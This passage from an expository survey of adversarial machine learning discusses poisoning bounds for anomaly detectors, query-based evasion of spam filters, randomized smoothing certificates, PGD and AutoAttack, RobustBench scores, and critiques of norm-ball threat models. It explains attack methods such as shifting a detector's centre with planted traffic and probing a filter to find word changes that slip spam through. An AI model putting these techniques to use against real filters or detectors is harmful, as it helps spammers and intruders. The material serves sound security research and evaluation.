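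Removing the oldest point or a random one gives the attacker about the same advantage. Another rule removes the point nearest to the new one, which might limit the attack because the attacker's points would mostly replace each other. Kloft and Laskov could not derive a formula for a whole attack on this rule, so they calculated the best single step and simulated 500 steps against a detector with 100 points. The displacement again grew in proportion to the number of attack points. It grew slowly with few features, but with many it grew faster than under the average-out rule.

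### An attacker with a share of the traffic

So far the attacker has sent all the new data, whereas a working detector also receives normal traffic. Kloft and Laskov next suppose that each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν and is otherwise normal. The attacker's points push the centre forward by 1/n of a radius each. Normal points lie, on average, at the original centre, so when the displacement is D, each of them pulls the centre back by D/n on average. The expected displacement therefore changes from one point to the next by

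[ν − (1 − ν)D]/n.

The push and the pull balance when D = ν/(1 − ν). The expected displacement approaches this limit but never passes it, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who controls 5 per cent of the traffic can move the centre by about 0.053 radii, and one who controls half can move it by one radius. Moving it by three radii requires more than 75 per cent of the traffic. Kloft and Laskov consider this a much stronger guarantee than the one for unlimited memory, under which the attacker only has to wait longer.

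The limit is itself an average, though, so the argument that security isn't about averages applies to it too, because the attacker needs only one moment when the centre has moved far enough. Kloft and Laskov address this by also bounding the variance, which shrinks as the window grows. If the attacker has 5 per cent of the traffic and the window holds 1,000 points, their formula allows a long-run standard deviation of up to about 0.024 radii, nearly half the limit itself. With 100,000 points the standard deviation is at most about 0.0024 radii, and the limit becomes a good guide to how far the centre can move.

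The proof also assumes that normal points come from one fixed distribution centred on the original centre. But the detector has a limited memory because normal traffic changes. If the traffic drifts towards A for innocent reasons, the attacker gets some help that the formula leaves out.

For simplicity, Kloft and Laskov also assume at first that the detector accepts every normal point, however far the centre has moved. This cannot hold in the example. The normal points all lie within one radius of the original centre, so once the centre has moved more than two radii, they are all outside the ball. The detector then rejects them, so they no longer pull the centre back, and the attacker could succeed with a smaller share than 75 per cent.

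They remove this assumption by adding a constraint on false alarms. Normal points outside the ball set off alarms, so an operator can monitor the false alarm rate and restore a safe earlier centre if it exceeds a limit α. The expected displacement is then at most

[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)].

If α is zero, the bound is again ν/(1 − ν). For an attacker with 5 per cent of the traffic, a limit of 0.5 per cent on false alarms raises the bound only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii. The proof requires the normal data to be symmetric about the centre along the direction of the attack, so that restoring the old centre does not itself help the attacker.

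### The bounds on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov hold that experiments cannot establish security, but they ran some to check whether real data fit the assumptions closely enough for the bounds to be useful. They recorded 145,069 web requests over ten days at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST and drew 2,950 of them at random as normal data. The attacks were 69 instances of 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer security. The detector's features were the counts of every possible three-byte sequence.

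An attacker has to send a request, not a point in feature space, and finding the byte sequence that best matches a given set of counts is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Kloft and Laskov approximated the best match by piecing together parts of normal requests, and placed the result where the server would ignore it. The centre moved about half as fast as the formula i/n predicts, which they attribute to such approximations. The attack was still practical. With full control of the traffic, a window of 250 points and the rule that removes the nearest point, the attacker had to replace between 2 and 35 per cent of the points, or fewer than 90 for even the most distant exploit. The theorems overestimate what a real attacker can do because they let the attacker place points anywhere, but in a security analysis it is safer to overestimate the attacker than to underestimate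 them.

They then used the limit ν/(1 − ν) to calculate what share of the traffic the attacker would need for each exploit. The exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the ball, so the required shares ranged from 5.5 to 15.2 per cent. Simulated attacks with the nearest and most distant exploits agreed well with these predictions. The attack with the most distant exploit succeeded with 16 per cent of the traffic and failed with 14 per cent. The attack with the nearest succeeded with 6 per cent and failed with 4.5 per cent.

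At these distances, the choice of memory rule makes little difference. To move a centre based on 1,000 points by 0.179 radii, an attacker who sends all the new data needs 179 points if the window is fixed and 197 if the detector never forgets. Unlimited memory looks secure because the number of points needed grows exponentially with distance, but that growth matters only for targets much further away than any of these exploits. Both formulas are correct, but a designer has to measure the distances to know whether the difference between them matters.

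### Costs and queries

Two earlier models cover evasion rather than poisoning. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats classification as a game in which both the attacker and the classifier have costs. Suppose a spam message earns its sender 5 cents if it gets through, and disguising a word costs 2 cents in lost sales. The spammer will disguise two words to get past the filter, but not three. A designer who knows these figures can predict which messages will be disguised and adjust the filter accordingly. Dalvi and colleagues construct a classifier that is optimal given the attacker's optimal strategy, and in their spam experiments it greatly outperformed one trained in the standard way.

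Their optimality result is limited in scope. Kloft and Laskov note that the analysis covers only one move by each side, because a longer game would be too complex, and that it doesn't calculate how much the attacker gains. A spammer who notices that the filter has changed can adapt again, after which the result no longer applies. In game theory the natural goal would be an equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. Thirteen years later, Dritsoula (2017) still called it an open problem to find the optimal classifier against an adaptive attacker with a realistic objective. Here "realistic" means that one side's loss need not be the other's gain. For example, a spammer who makes an advertisement less readable loses sales, but the filter's user gains nothing.

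Lowd and Meek, whose attacker has to learn about the classifier by experiment, ask how many queries this takes. The attacker can submit any input and see its label, and starts with one input that the classifier blocks and one that it passes. The attacker also has an ideal input, such as the advertisement that would sell best. The cost of using another input x is the sum of the changes to its features, each multiplied by a weight for how much the attacker minds that change:

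a(x) = a₁|x₁ − x₁*| + a₂|x₂ − x₂*| + … ,

where x* is the ideal input. The attacker wants the cheapest input that passes, or one that costs at most k times as much. Lowd and Meek regard the task as feasible if the number of queries grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and the length of the description of the classifier and the two starting inputs.

They prove that this is feasible for every linear classifier with continuous features. The attacker changes the blocked input into the passed one, one feature at a time, until the label flips, which identifies a feature that affects the label. The attacker then adjusts this feature in ever smaller steps to find an input almost exactly on the boundary. From there, the attacker changes each other feature in turn and measures how far it must move to flip the label, which gives its weight relative to the first. The lowest-cost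 attack changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. The attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as desired by making more queries.

Word filters are harder to analyse because a word is either present or absent, so the attacker cannot add a fraction of it. Even determining whether a particular word ever affects the result is NP-complete, and so probably infeasible for large filters. But the attacker doesn't need to know this. Starting from a legitimate email that passes, the attacker undoes its differences from the ideal spam one by one, keeping each reversal that does not get the message blocked. The attacker also tries replacing any two remaining differences with a single new one. If every word change is equally undesirable to the attacker, then once no such step works, the message has at most twice as many differences from the ideal spam as the best message that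 passes.

Lowd and Meek tried this method on the two filters trained on Hotmail messages, running it 1,000 times for each filter and word list. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the typical attack on the naive Bayes filter changed 23 words and took 261,000 queries. The maximum entropy filter was more accurate in the ordinary test but easier to evade, and the typical attack on it changed 10 words and took 119,000 queries. With only the 1,000 most common words, the attacker needed about a tenth as many queries but had to change somewhat more words. No attack changed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of words. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a first word that changed the label, which were 16 per cent of those against naive Bayes and 28 per cent of those against maximum entropy.

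Lowd and Meek's theorems guarantee that an attacker will succeed, so they prove that certain classifiers are weak. A guarantee for the defender would have to show that every attacker needs an impractical number of queries. Lowd and Meek give one example, a classifier that passes only two inputs. An attacker who knows one of them can find the other only by luck or exhaustive search. Such a classifier would not make a useful email filter, and Lowd and Meek leave open which useful classifiers are provably hard to reverse-engineer. An attack that is feasible by their definition may also be impractical, because a mail provider would probably notice 261,000 test messages to one account.

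### Certificates from random noise

Kloft and Laskov thought that a proof had to concern a specific algorithm. Randomized smoothing largely avoids this requirement by putting a simple, well-understood procedure around a classifier that may be too complicated to analyse. The resulting certificate against evasion holds whatever classifier is inside.

Let f be the base classifier, for example a neural network that recognises images. To label an image x, the smoothed classifier g adds random noise to x many times, has f label each noisy copy, and returns the commonest label. The noise is Gaussian, which means that every number in the input receives an independent error from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the commonest label and pB the probability of the runner-up. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise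 Adversarial Robustness* (2024) states the guarantee as follows: g gives the same label to every input within a distance R of x, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Distance here is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable is below with probability p. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

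The formula comes from a worst-case argument. If an attacker moves the input by a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the share of copies given each label can change. The leading label's probability falls most when f has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, and it then drops from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). The runner-up's probability can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). The label cannot change before these two bounds are equal, and solving for d gives R. In the example, both bounds reach one half at a distance of 1.16.

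For a large network, nobody can calculate pA exactly, so the assessor estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. The argument that experiments cannot establish security doesn't apply here, because the defender draws the noise without any influence from the attacker, and so the sample comes from exactly the distribution that the theorem is about. The certificate still has a small, known probability of being wrong. Sampling also limits the radius. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, an assessor who wants 99.9 per cent confidence can put pA at about 0.99993. If pB is set to the remainder, a simplification described in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020), the radius is about 1.9 for σ = 0.5, the largest that a sample of that size can give.

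The designer can raise this ceiling by choosing a larger σ, but more noise makes the copies harder to recognise. If doubling σ to 1 reduces pA to 0.8 and raises pB to 0.2, the radius shrinks from 1.16 to 0.84. The designer can't choose σ from the formula alone and has to try several values with the actual base classifier and data.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) presents randomized smoothing as a solution to two problems. Attackers had broken many defences that were supported only by tests, and proofs about the networks themselves had not been shown to work for networks of modern size. With smoothing, the designer only has to train a base classifier that does well on noisy inputs, which is an ordinary learning problem.

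One objection to treating certificates as evidence of security is that they guarantee only that the label stays the same. If a smoothed classifier wrongly passes a malicious file, a certificate for that file guarantees that the classifier will also pass the file's near neighbours. Designers can respond by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. But this is an average over a test set, and an attacker doesn't have to start from a typical input. They can look for malicious files that the classifier already mislabels and use them unchanged.

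A defender of certificates can answer that the smoothed classifier can calculate a radius for every new input. If that radius is larger than any change the attacker could have made, the original input would have received the same label. A test cannot offer this guarantee for each new input. Operators could send inputs with a small radius to a human. However, calculating the radius takes many runs of the base classifier each time, and the classifier still makes ordinary errors.

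The shape of the protected region is another limitation. The 2019 paper shows that if all the assessor knows about f is how it labels noisy copies, the changes that Gaussian smoothing provably withstands form exactly a ball. An attacker who can change a few features a lot may easily leave the ball. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) mentions negative results about smoothing, as well as extensions to regions of other shapes, some of which allow larger changes in some directions than in others. Choosing such a shape requires some idea of what attackers will change. For an email filter that records which words occur, Gaussian noise doesn't make sense without adaptation, because a noisy copy might have a value of 0.4 for "pills" when the word can only be present or absent.

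### The same theorem with different inputs

Biggio and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the few theoretical models then available did not yet give designers practical guidelines and tools. The critical shares that Kloft and Laskov calculated are arguably an exception, since an operator can compare them with real traffic. That comparison shows how much the same detector's security can vary between sites.

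Kloft and Laskov say that a realistic ν depends on the application, and that sending 5 to 20 per cent of the traffic to a highly visible website is likely to be prohibitively expensive. But the institute whose traffic they recorded received only about 14,500 requests a day. To make up 15.2 per cent of the total, an attacker would have to send about 2,600 requests a day, which takes one computer and very little effort. At a site with ten million requests a day, the same share means 1.8 million. The detector, exploit and theorem are the same at both sites, and the bound of 15.2 per cent is correct at both, but only the larger site's operator has much reason to be reassured by it.

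Each site also has to choose its own window size n. A larger window slows the attacker, but it makes the detector slower to learn about legitimate changes. How much protection it gives depends on the site's traffic. An attacker who has to send 3,000 points without standing out may need an hour at one site and several months at another.

In the query-counting model, the application supplies the cost function, and whether a theorem applies can depend on it. The guarantee that an attacker can get past a word filter for at most twice the minimum cost holds if all words cost the same to change. If some words, such as the product's name, cost the spammer more to change than others, the proof doesn't cover this kind of filter and so doesn't establish how well a real spammer could do.

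A certified radius needs interpretation too. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 in a classifier with ten features covers a change of 0.37 to all of them at once. In a classifier of 224 by 224 colour images, which have 150,528 features, the same radius covers a change of only 0.003 to each, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Two classifiers with the same σ and the same certificate can therefore differ greatly in what they withstand, and a table of certified radii for different applications would not rank them by security.

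Each of these theorems also leaves out attacks outside its threat model. Kloft and Laskov explicitly exclude mimicry, in which the attacker disguises the exploit as normal traffic, and floods of junk that set off false alarms. An attacker who cannot control 15 per cent of the traffic may turn to mimicry instead. The false alarm limit might even create a new target, since an attacker can stop the detector from learning by deliberately pushing the false alarm rate over the limit.

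A designer can sometimes make an assumption true rather than estimate it. For example, an operator who takes no more than 5 per cent of the training data from any one sender limits ν, and the nearest of the 20 exploits would then be just out of reach on average. This works only if each attacker counts as one sender, which may be nearly true on a company network where every user logs in. But an attacker on a public website may be able to rent thousands of addresses, and the proof does not account for what they cost.

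## The case for one fixed test problem

Assessors have to choose an attack budget whether they follow the general procedure or prove a theorem. If two assessors choose different budgets, nobody can compare their results. Some researchers therefore want everybody to work on one problem with the same data, attacker and budget, and they accept that this problem will be artificial.

The most common test problem comes from image recognition. The attacker tries to make the classifier mislabel an image but may change the image only slightly. Without that limit there would be nothing to test, because the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, and a classifier that answered "dog" would be right.

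Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. An attacker who can alter an image a lot can also alter it a little, so a classifier that fails against small changes also fails against an attacker with more freedom. A bad score against small changes is therefore enough to show that a classifier is insecure.

The small-change problem has a clear goal, a simple attacker and an obvious measure of success, yet it remains largely unsolved after a decade of research. If researchers cannot make progress on it, Rando and colleagues see little hope for problems in which even success is hard to define, such as stopping a language model from producing harmful text. They think it is still useful to demonstrate a dangerous flaw in a real system, even without a precise definition of harm. But they argue that researchers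 who want to understand why attacks succeed should pick formal sub-problems on which they can measure progress and build on each other's results.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached much the same conclusion in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They propose splitting vague goals into measurable parts and tracking each part on a public leaderboard, without expecting any one study to cover all of them.

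Robustness to small changes is necessary for security only if the real attacker can make those changes. Someone who uploads an image file can adjust every pixel in it, but a spammer cannot add 3 per cent of a word. We would therefore learn little about a spam filter's security from its failure against fractional changes.

### Small changes inside a norm ball

Let x be an image, y its correct label and f the classifier. A loss function L measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 if it is 0.1. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves this problem:

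maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The images within the limit form the norm ball of radius ε around x. A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after the attacker has made the most damaging change allowed within the ball around each image.

The size of a change, ‖δ‖, depends on the measure of distance. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the image. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance used in randomized smoothing.

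The most popular version of the problem uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, such as cats, frogs and trucks. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Each number is a brightness from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. Under the L∞ distance with ε = 8/255, the attacker can raise or lower each number by up to 8 on the original scale, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. The changed values must stay between 0 and 255.

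The usual L2 limit for the same pictures is 0.5. The attacker can use all of it to change one colour value by 127 steps, or spread it over all 3,072 values and change each by about 2.3 steps. The L∞ limit of 8 steps allows only the second change. Conversely, an attacker who changes every value by the full 8 steps stays within the L∞ limit but covers an L2 distance of 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit.

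### Projected gradient descent

Even if brightness is limited to whole-number values, an L∞ ball of this size can contain as many as 17³⁰⁷² images, a number with about 3,780 digits. That is too many to test, and Schwinn and colleagues note that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard in most practical settings. Testers therefore search for an image the classifier gets wrong with projected gradient descent (PGD), which improves a change to the original image in small steps.

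For CIFAR-10, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use PGD as follows when they train a classifier:

1. Start with a random change inside the ball.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each of the 3,072 numbers, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every number by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
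4. Project the result back into the ball by reducing any change of more than 8/255 to exactly 8/255.
5. Repeat from step 2 until ten rounds are complete.

Suppose one colour value is 100 in the original and the random start changes it to 103. If raising it increases the loss in each of the next three rounds, it goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If the gradient changes sign in the fourth round because other pixels have changed, the value drops to 106.

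Step 3 ignores how steep the gradient is because the L∞ distance limits the change to each number separately, and the attacker might as well change them all. The L2 distance limits the combined change, so the attacker moves in the direction of the gradient itself and, if the combined change is too large, scales it down proportionally.

PGD is also used to defend classifiers. In adversarial training, the designer attacks each training image and teaches the classifier to label the altered image correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with a ten-step attack, each round of training takes nine times as much computation. Most classifiers with high robust accuracy are trained this way.

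PGD can stop at an image whose loss is higher than its neighbours' but far below the maximum in the ball of allowed perturbations. A tester who uses it may therefore overestimate robust accuracy, and cannot tell by how much without a stronger attack or a certificate.

### AutoAttack

Scores on a shared problem are comparable only if everyone attacks equally hard, and for years they did not. Schwinn and colleagues blame much of the past decade's lack of progress on researchers who pursued better benchmark numbers without rigorous evaluation. A researcher who wants a high score has little reason to tune the attack well.

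In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) set out to remove the tester's choices. They found that the results of PGD depend heavily on the step size and that extra rounds often bring no improvement. Their version, Auto-PGD, leaves the tester to choose only the number of rounds. It begins with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last check have raised the loss, it halves the step size and continues from the best picture so far. It also halves the step size if the best result has stopped improving.

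Cross-entropy causes a different failure. Suppose a classifier gives a picture raw scores of 3 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and −1 for "frog", which it converts into a probability of 0.87 for "cat". If a designer multiplies all raw scores by 100, every picture keeps its label, but the probability of "cat" rounds to 1 in the computer's arithmetic. The gradient then becomes zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found one published CIFAR-10 classifier for which nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing its scores by a constant, which cannot change any label, alone gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

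They propose a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores:

−(score of the correct label − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

In the example, the loss is −(3 − 1)/(3 − (−1)) = −0.5, and multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change it. The loss is positive only when the classifier gives a wrong label. Across 43 classifiers, average robust accuracy was 54.84 per cent under the best ordinary PGD version with cross-entropy and 48.53 per cent under Auto-PGD with the new loss.

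AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one using cross-entropy and the other using the new loss to target each of nine wrong labels in turn. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes up to 5,000 queries with random changes to the picture. It doesn't use gradients, so it can help when they are misleading. A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

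A tutorial by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, shows how measured robust accuracy falls as the attack improves. Their classifier correctly labels 46 of 50 clean pictures. Ordinary PGD leaves 29 of the 50 correct, a robust accuracy of 58 per cent. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy leaves 27, and adding the new loss leaves 26, or 52 per cent. The classifier didn't change, so a researcher who stopped at PGD would have overstated its robust accuracy by six points.

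Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. They found lower robust accuracy than the original researchers in all but two cases, and for 13 classifiers it was more than 10 per cent lower. They propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, though they do not regard it as the ultimate attack.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that began as a list of AutoAttack results. Its automatic test is reliable partly because Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that it cannot assess. A classifier must generally have non-zero gradients, must always give the same output for the same input, and must not run an optimisation of its own before it answers. Croce and colleagues explain that defences that break these rules often just make gradient-based attacks harder to carry out, but they acknowledge that some, such as randomized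 smoothing, come with real guarantees.

The maintainers also invite adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence, and list the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found. Any score can therefore fall later, even though the test problem stays the same. A classifier called MeanSparse has the highest score on the main list under AutoAttack, 75.28 per cent, but an adaptive attack lowers it to 73.10 per cent, which puts it in second place. Another entry falls from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent.

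On 2 April 2026, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at the L∞ budget of 8/255 was 73.71 per cent. That classifier, by Bartoldson and colleagues, has a clean accuracy of 93.68 per cent. An ordinary classifier on the same list scores 94.78 per cent on clean pictures and zero under attack. The defended classifier with the highest clean accuracy, 95.23 per cent, has a robust accuracy of 68.06 per cent.

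The table gives the most robust classifier on each of four lists. The 2026 figures for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, come from RobustBench on 3 April. Those for the L2 distance and for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, come from the models Croce and colleagues offered for download on 22 May. The historical figures come from RobustBench in late 2020, when it covered only CIFAR-10.

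| Pictures and budget | Robust, 2026 | Clean, 2026 | Robust, late 2020 (history) | Clean, late 2020 (history) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | 80.53% | 94.74% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | no list | no list |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | no list | no list |

The lists are an incomplete record of the field. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports an L∞ robust accuracy of 71.0 per cent on ImageNet for a billion-parameter model trained on a billion images, but the download list does not include that model.

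Defenders can cite the main list as evidence that a fixed problem makes progress visible. The influential classifier that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04 per cent on that list. The best figure had risen by about 22 points by late 2020 and by another 8 by 2024. The list also shows when progress stops. In April 2026 the leader was still an entry from 2024, and no entry was newer. This may be because the problem is hard or because researchers have moved on to language models, as Rando and colleagues observe.

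Some of the improvement comes from more data and computing power. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best classifier with 300 million synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 supplies 50,000 for training. RobustBench marks the use of extra data, but its ranking does not distinguish better methods from greater computing power. Bartoldson and colleagues made that distinction themselves by showing that they could match the previous leader with 20 per cent less training computation.

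The ranking seems to carry over from one set of pictures to another. Five of the ten highest entries for CIFAR-10 have a counterpart of the same design on the CIFAR-100 list. Their order is the same on both lists, except that the third of the five drops to last on CIFAR-100, by less than half a point. The scores themselves differ greatly, with the best of the five having a robust accuracy of 70.69 per cent on CIFAR-10 but 42.66 per cent on CIFAR-100.

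A common test also lets people compare results that would otherwise appear in separate studies. One classifier on the main list has a proof that its robust accuracy is at least 32.24 per cent, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64 per cent, so the proven and measured figures differ by only 0.4 percentage points. However, its clean accuracy is only 44.73 per cent.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, used 186 RobustBench entries to measure how much less accurate robust classifiers are on clean data. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers under the L∞ budget are on average 5.85 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 99.5 per cent. The gap is 13.06 points on ImageNet and 21.21 on CIFAR-100. Part of the gap is due to the ordinary classifiers' better designs. Over all 98 entries on the main list, the average gap falls from 12.01 points to 7.59 when Bunzel compares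 each classifier with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design.

The long effort on one problem has also exposed a flaw in it. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to their training results and predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90 per cent, however much computation anyone uses. In a small study, they showed people the pictures that AutoAttack had produced against their best classifier. People also got only about 90 per cent right, because roughly a tenth of the altered pictures no longer fitted their original labels. A change of 8 steps per number is evidently sometimes large enough to make a label wrong, and a score of 73.71 per cent looks better against a ceiling of 90 than against one of 100. They want attacks that produce only valid pictures. That would make the test fairer, but the scores collected since 2018 would no longer be comparable with new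 ones.

### What the fixed problem leaves out

The attacker in the norm-ball problem has white-box access and can query the classifier without limit. Schwinn and colleagues defend this with the common argument that security should not rely on secrets, and add that full access makes attacks stronger and so makes the measurement more accurate. These are good reasons to assume full access in a worst-case assessment, but a designer who relies on blocking suspicious queries cannot use RobustBench to test whether that works.

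The test problem also leaves out poisoning, because the attacker never touches the training data. Those who favour formal sub-problems can reply that poisoning should have its own test. A classifier would then have two scores, and someone who knows the application would have to decide how much each matters.

Large changes are outside the ball by definition. Part of the reply is that training against small changes can help with other kinds. The billion-parameter ImageNet models trained for the L∞ distance beat earlier models of that type by about 14 points when tested with L2 attacks. The evidence is mixed for common corruptions, such as blur or bad weather, which involve no attacker and which RobustBench lists separately. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog, Croce and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier labelled 74.4 per cent correctly, while three classifiers trained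 against small L∞ changes labelled between 22.0 and 38.8 per cent correctly. Averaged over all types of corruption, however, such training does help. One L∞-trained classifier reaches 82.82 per cent, against 73.46 for the ordinary one.

The attacker's costs are the hardest omission to defend. The norm-ball problem lets an attacker make any change inside the ball at no cost, but none outside it. Schwinn and colleagues would add computing effort to the description of the attacker's capabilities, which would at least separate attacks that need little computation from those that need a lot. But a spammer's lost sales and a forger's materials do not depend on how long a computer runs, and no fixed value of ε can represent both.

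## The case for starting from the application

Some researchers think that a classifier is secure or insecure only against a particular attacker of a particular system, and that an assessor should therefore study both, including the attacker's costs, before choosing a test. This view is older than the norm-ball problem. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson took network intrusion detection as their case in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) and pointed out problems that were keeping machine learning from working well in computer security.

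In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) used this argument against the norm-ball problem itself. They found that well over fifty recent papers on defences, many of them motivated by security, used much the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random input and may change it by at most ε. They knew of no applied work that both used these rules to secure a real system and modelled the threats to it. They did not object to studying small changes to learn how neural networks behave, and they exempted some older research on spam, malware and intrusion detection from their criticism. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) still found it unclear how this threat model applied to deployed image classifiers or to other kinds of data.

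### What the attacker has to preserve

An attacker who changes an input usually needs to preserve something about it. Gilmer and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker needs to preserve and whether they can choose the starting input.

| Type of attack | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, changed so that nobody can tell | None found |
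| Content-preserving change | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or function | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

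People who watch a pirated stream of a boxing match want to avoid paying, so they put up with odd cropping, a wide border or a film of somebody's television screen as long as they can follow the fight. Pirates already use these tricks, which can change nearly every pixel. A spammer who puts an advertisement in an image has even more freedom and can draw the whole image from scratch, so there is no original to measure its distance from.

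Norm-ball tests most closely match an attacker who can make only indistinguishable changes. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would be limited in this way and did not find a convincing one. Attackers often benefit from subtlety, since it lets them deny what they did or use a trick for longer. But if a subtle change fails, they can make a cruder one or start from a different input. The usual distances are also poor measures of how visible a change is. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, yet for most photographs it is a large change under any of these distances.

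A security assessment also has to consider whether the attacker or the designer moves first. If a spammer's method does not depend on the filter, the filter's designer can collect examples of it and train on them. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter that Sculley, Wachman and Brodley built to withstand deliberate misspellings, a common trick at the time. The filter would do poorly on a worst-case test, because a cleverer spammer could still beat it, but it was useful against the spammers who existed then.

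### Easier ways to make a classifier fail

Researchers often justify studying small changes with the example of a stop sign altered so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that a vandal can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either works in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers have to make the cars safe even when a sign is missing. Similarly, drivers who want to avoid traffic cameras could compute a subtle pattern for their licence plate, but a person may look at the photograph if the camera misreads the plate. If they use a clear spray that overexposes the photograph instead, neither the camera nor the person can read the plate.

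In the simplest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the classifier gets the input wrong. Many defences against small changes make this easier because they raise the error rate on unaltered inputs. The robust classifier that led the CIFAR-10 list in April 2026 mislabels 6.32 per cent of unaltered pictures, while the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison mislabels about 0.5 per cent. An attacker who submits random pictures until one is mislabelled needs about 16 tries on average against the robust classifier and 200 against the ordinary one.

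Gilmer and colleagues also tested attackers who only have to preserve an image's content. They used a classifier of handwritten digits by Madry and colleagues that nobody had yet broken within its L∞ limit of 0.3 (pixel values range from 0 to 1). When the attacker could change any pixel more than two steps from the digit's strokes, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero, although the digits remained perfectly legible. A cruder attack, which required no knowledge of the classifier, drew a line across the image at a random angle. Half of these attacks succeeded within six queries.

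A larger ε would not have helped. The images with altered backgrounds are so far from the originals that a ball large enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits. A classifier that assigned the same label throughout such a ball would misclassify some of those pictures.

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a designer should assume a higher error rate makes a system less secure. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, dissents in the same paper. He thinks that the sheer number of errors matters less than how easily attackers can find and repeat them. A simple gradient attack finds errors in most undefended classifiers with high probability, even though those errors make up a vanishing share of all possible inputs. He would choose between classifiers by estimating how often they will face an attacker. If attackers supply a share p of the inputs, the expected accuracy is

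(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × robust accuracy.

In an example reproduced in the paper, a defended classifier beats an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1 per cent of the time. The same calculation can be done for two classifiers on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, an ordinary one with a clean accuracy of 94.78 per cent and a robust accuracy of zero, and the leader, with 93.68 and 73.71 per cent. The leader is the better choice once attackers are present more than about 1.5 per cent of the time. This gives the leaderboard a practical use, though the rest of the paper allows it almost none. But only the operator can estimate how often attackers are present, and the calculation assumes that they stay inside the norm ball.

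### What real attackers do

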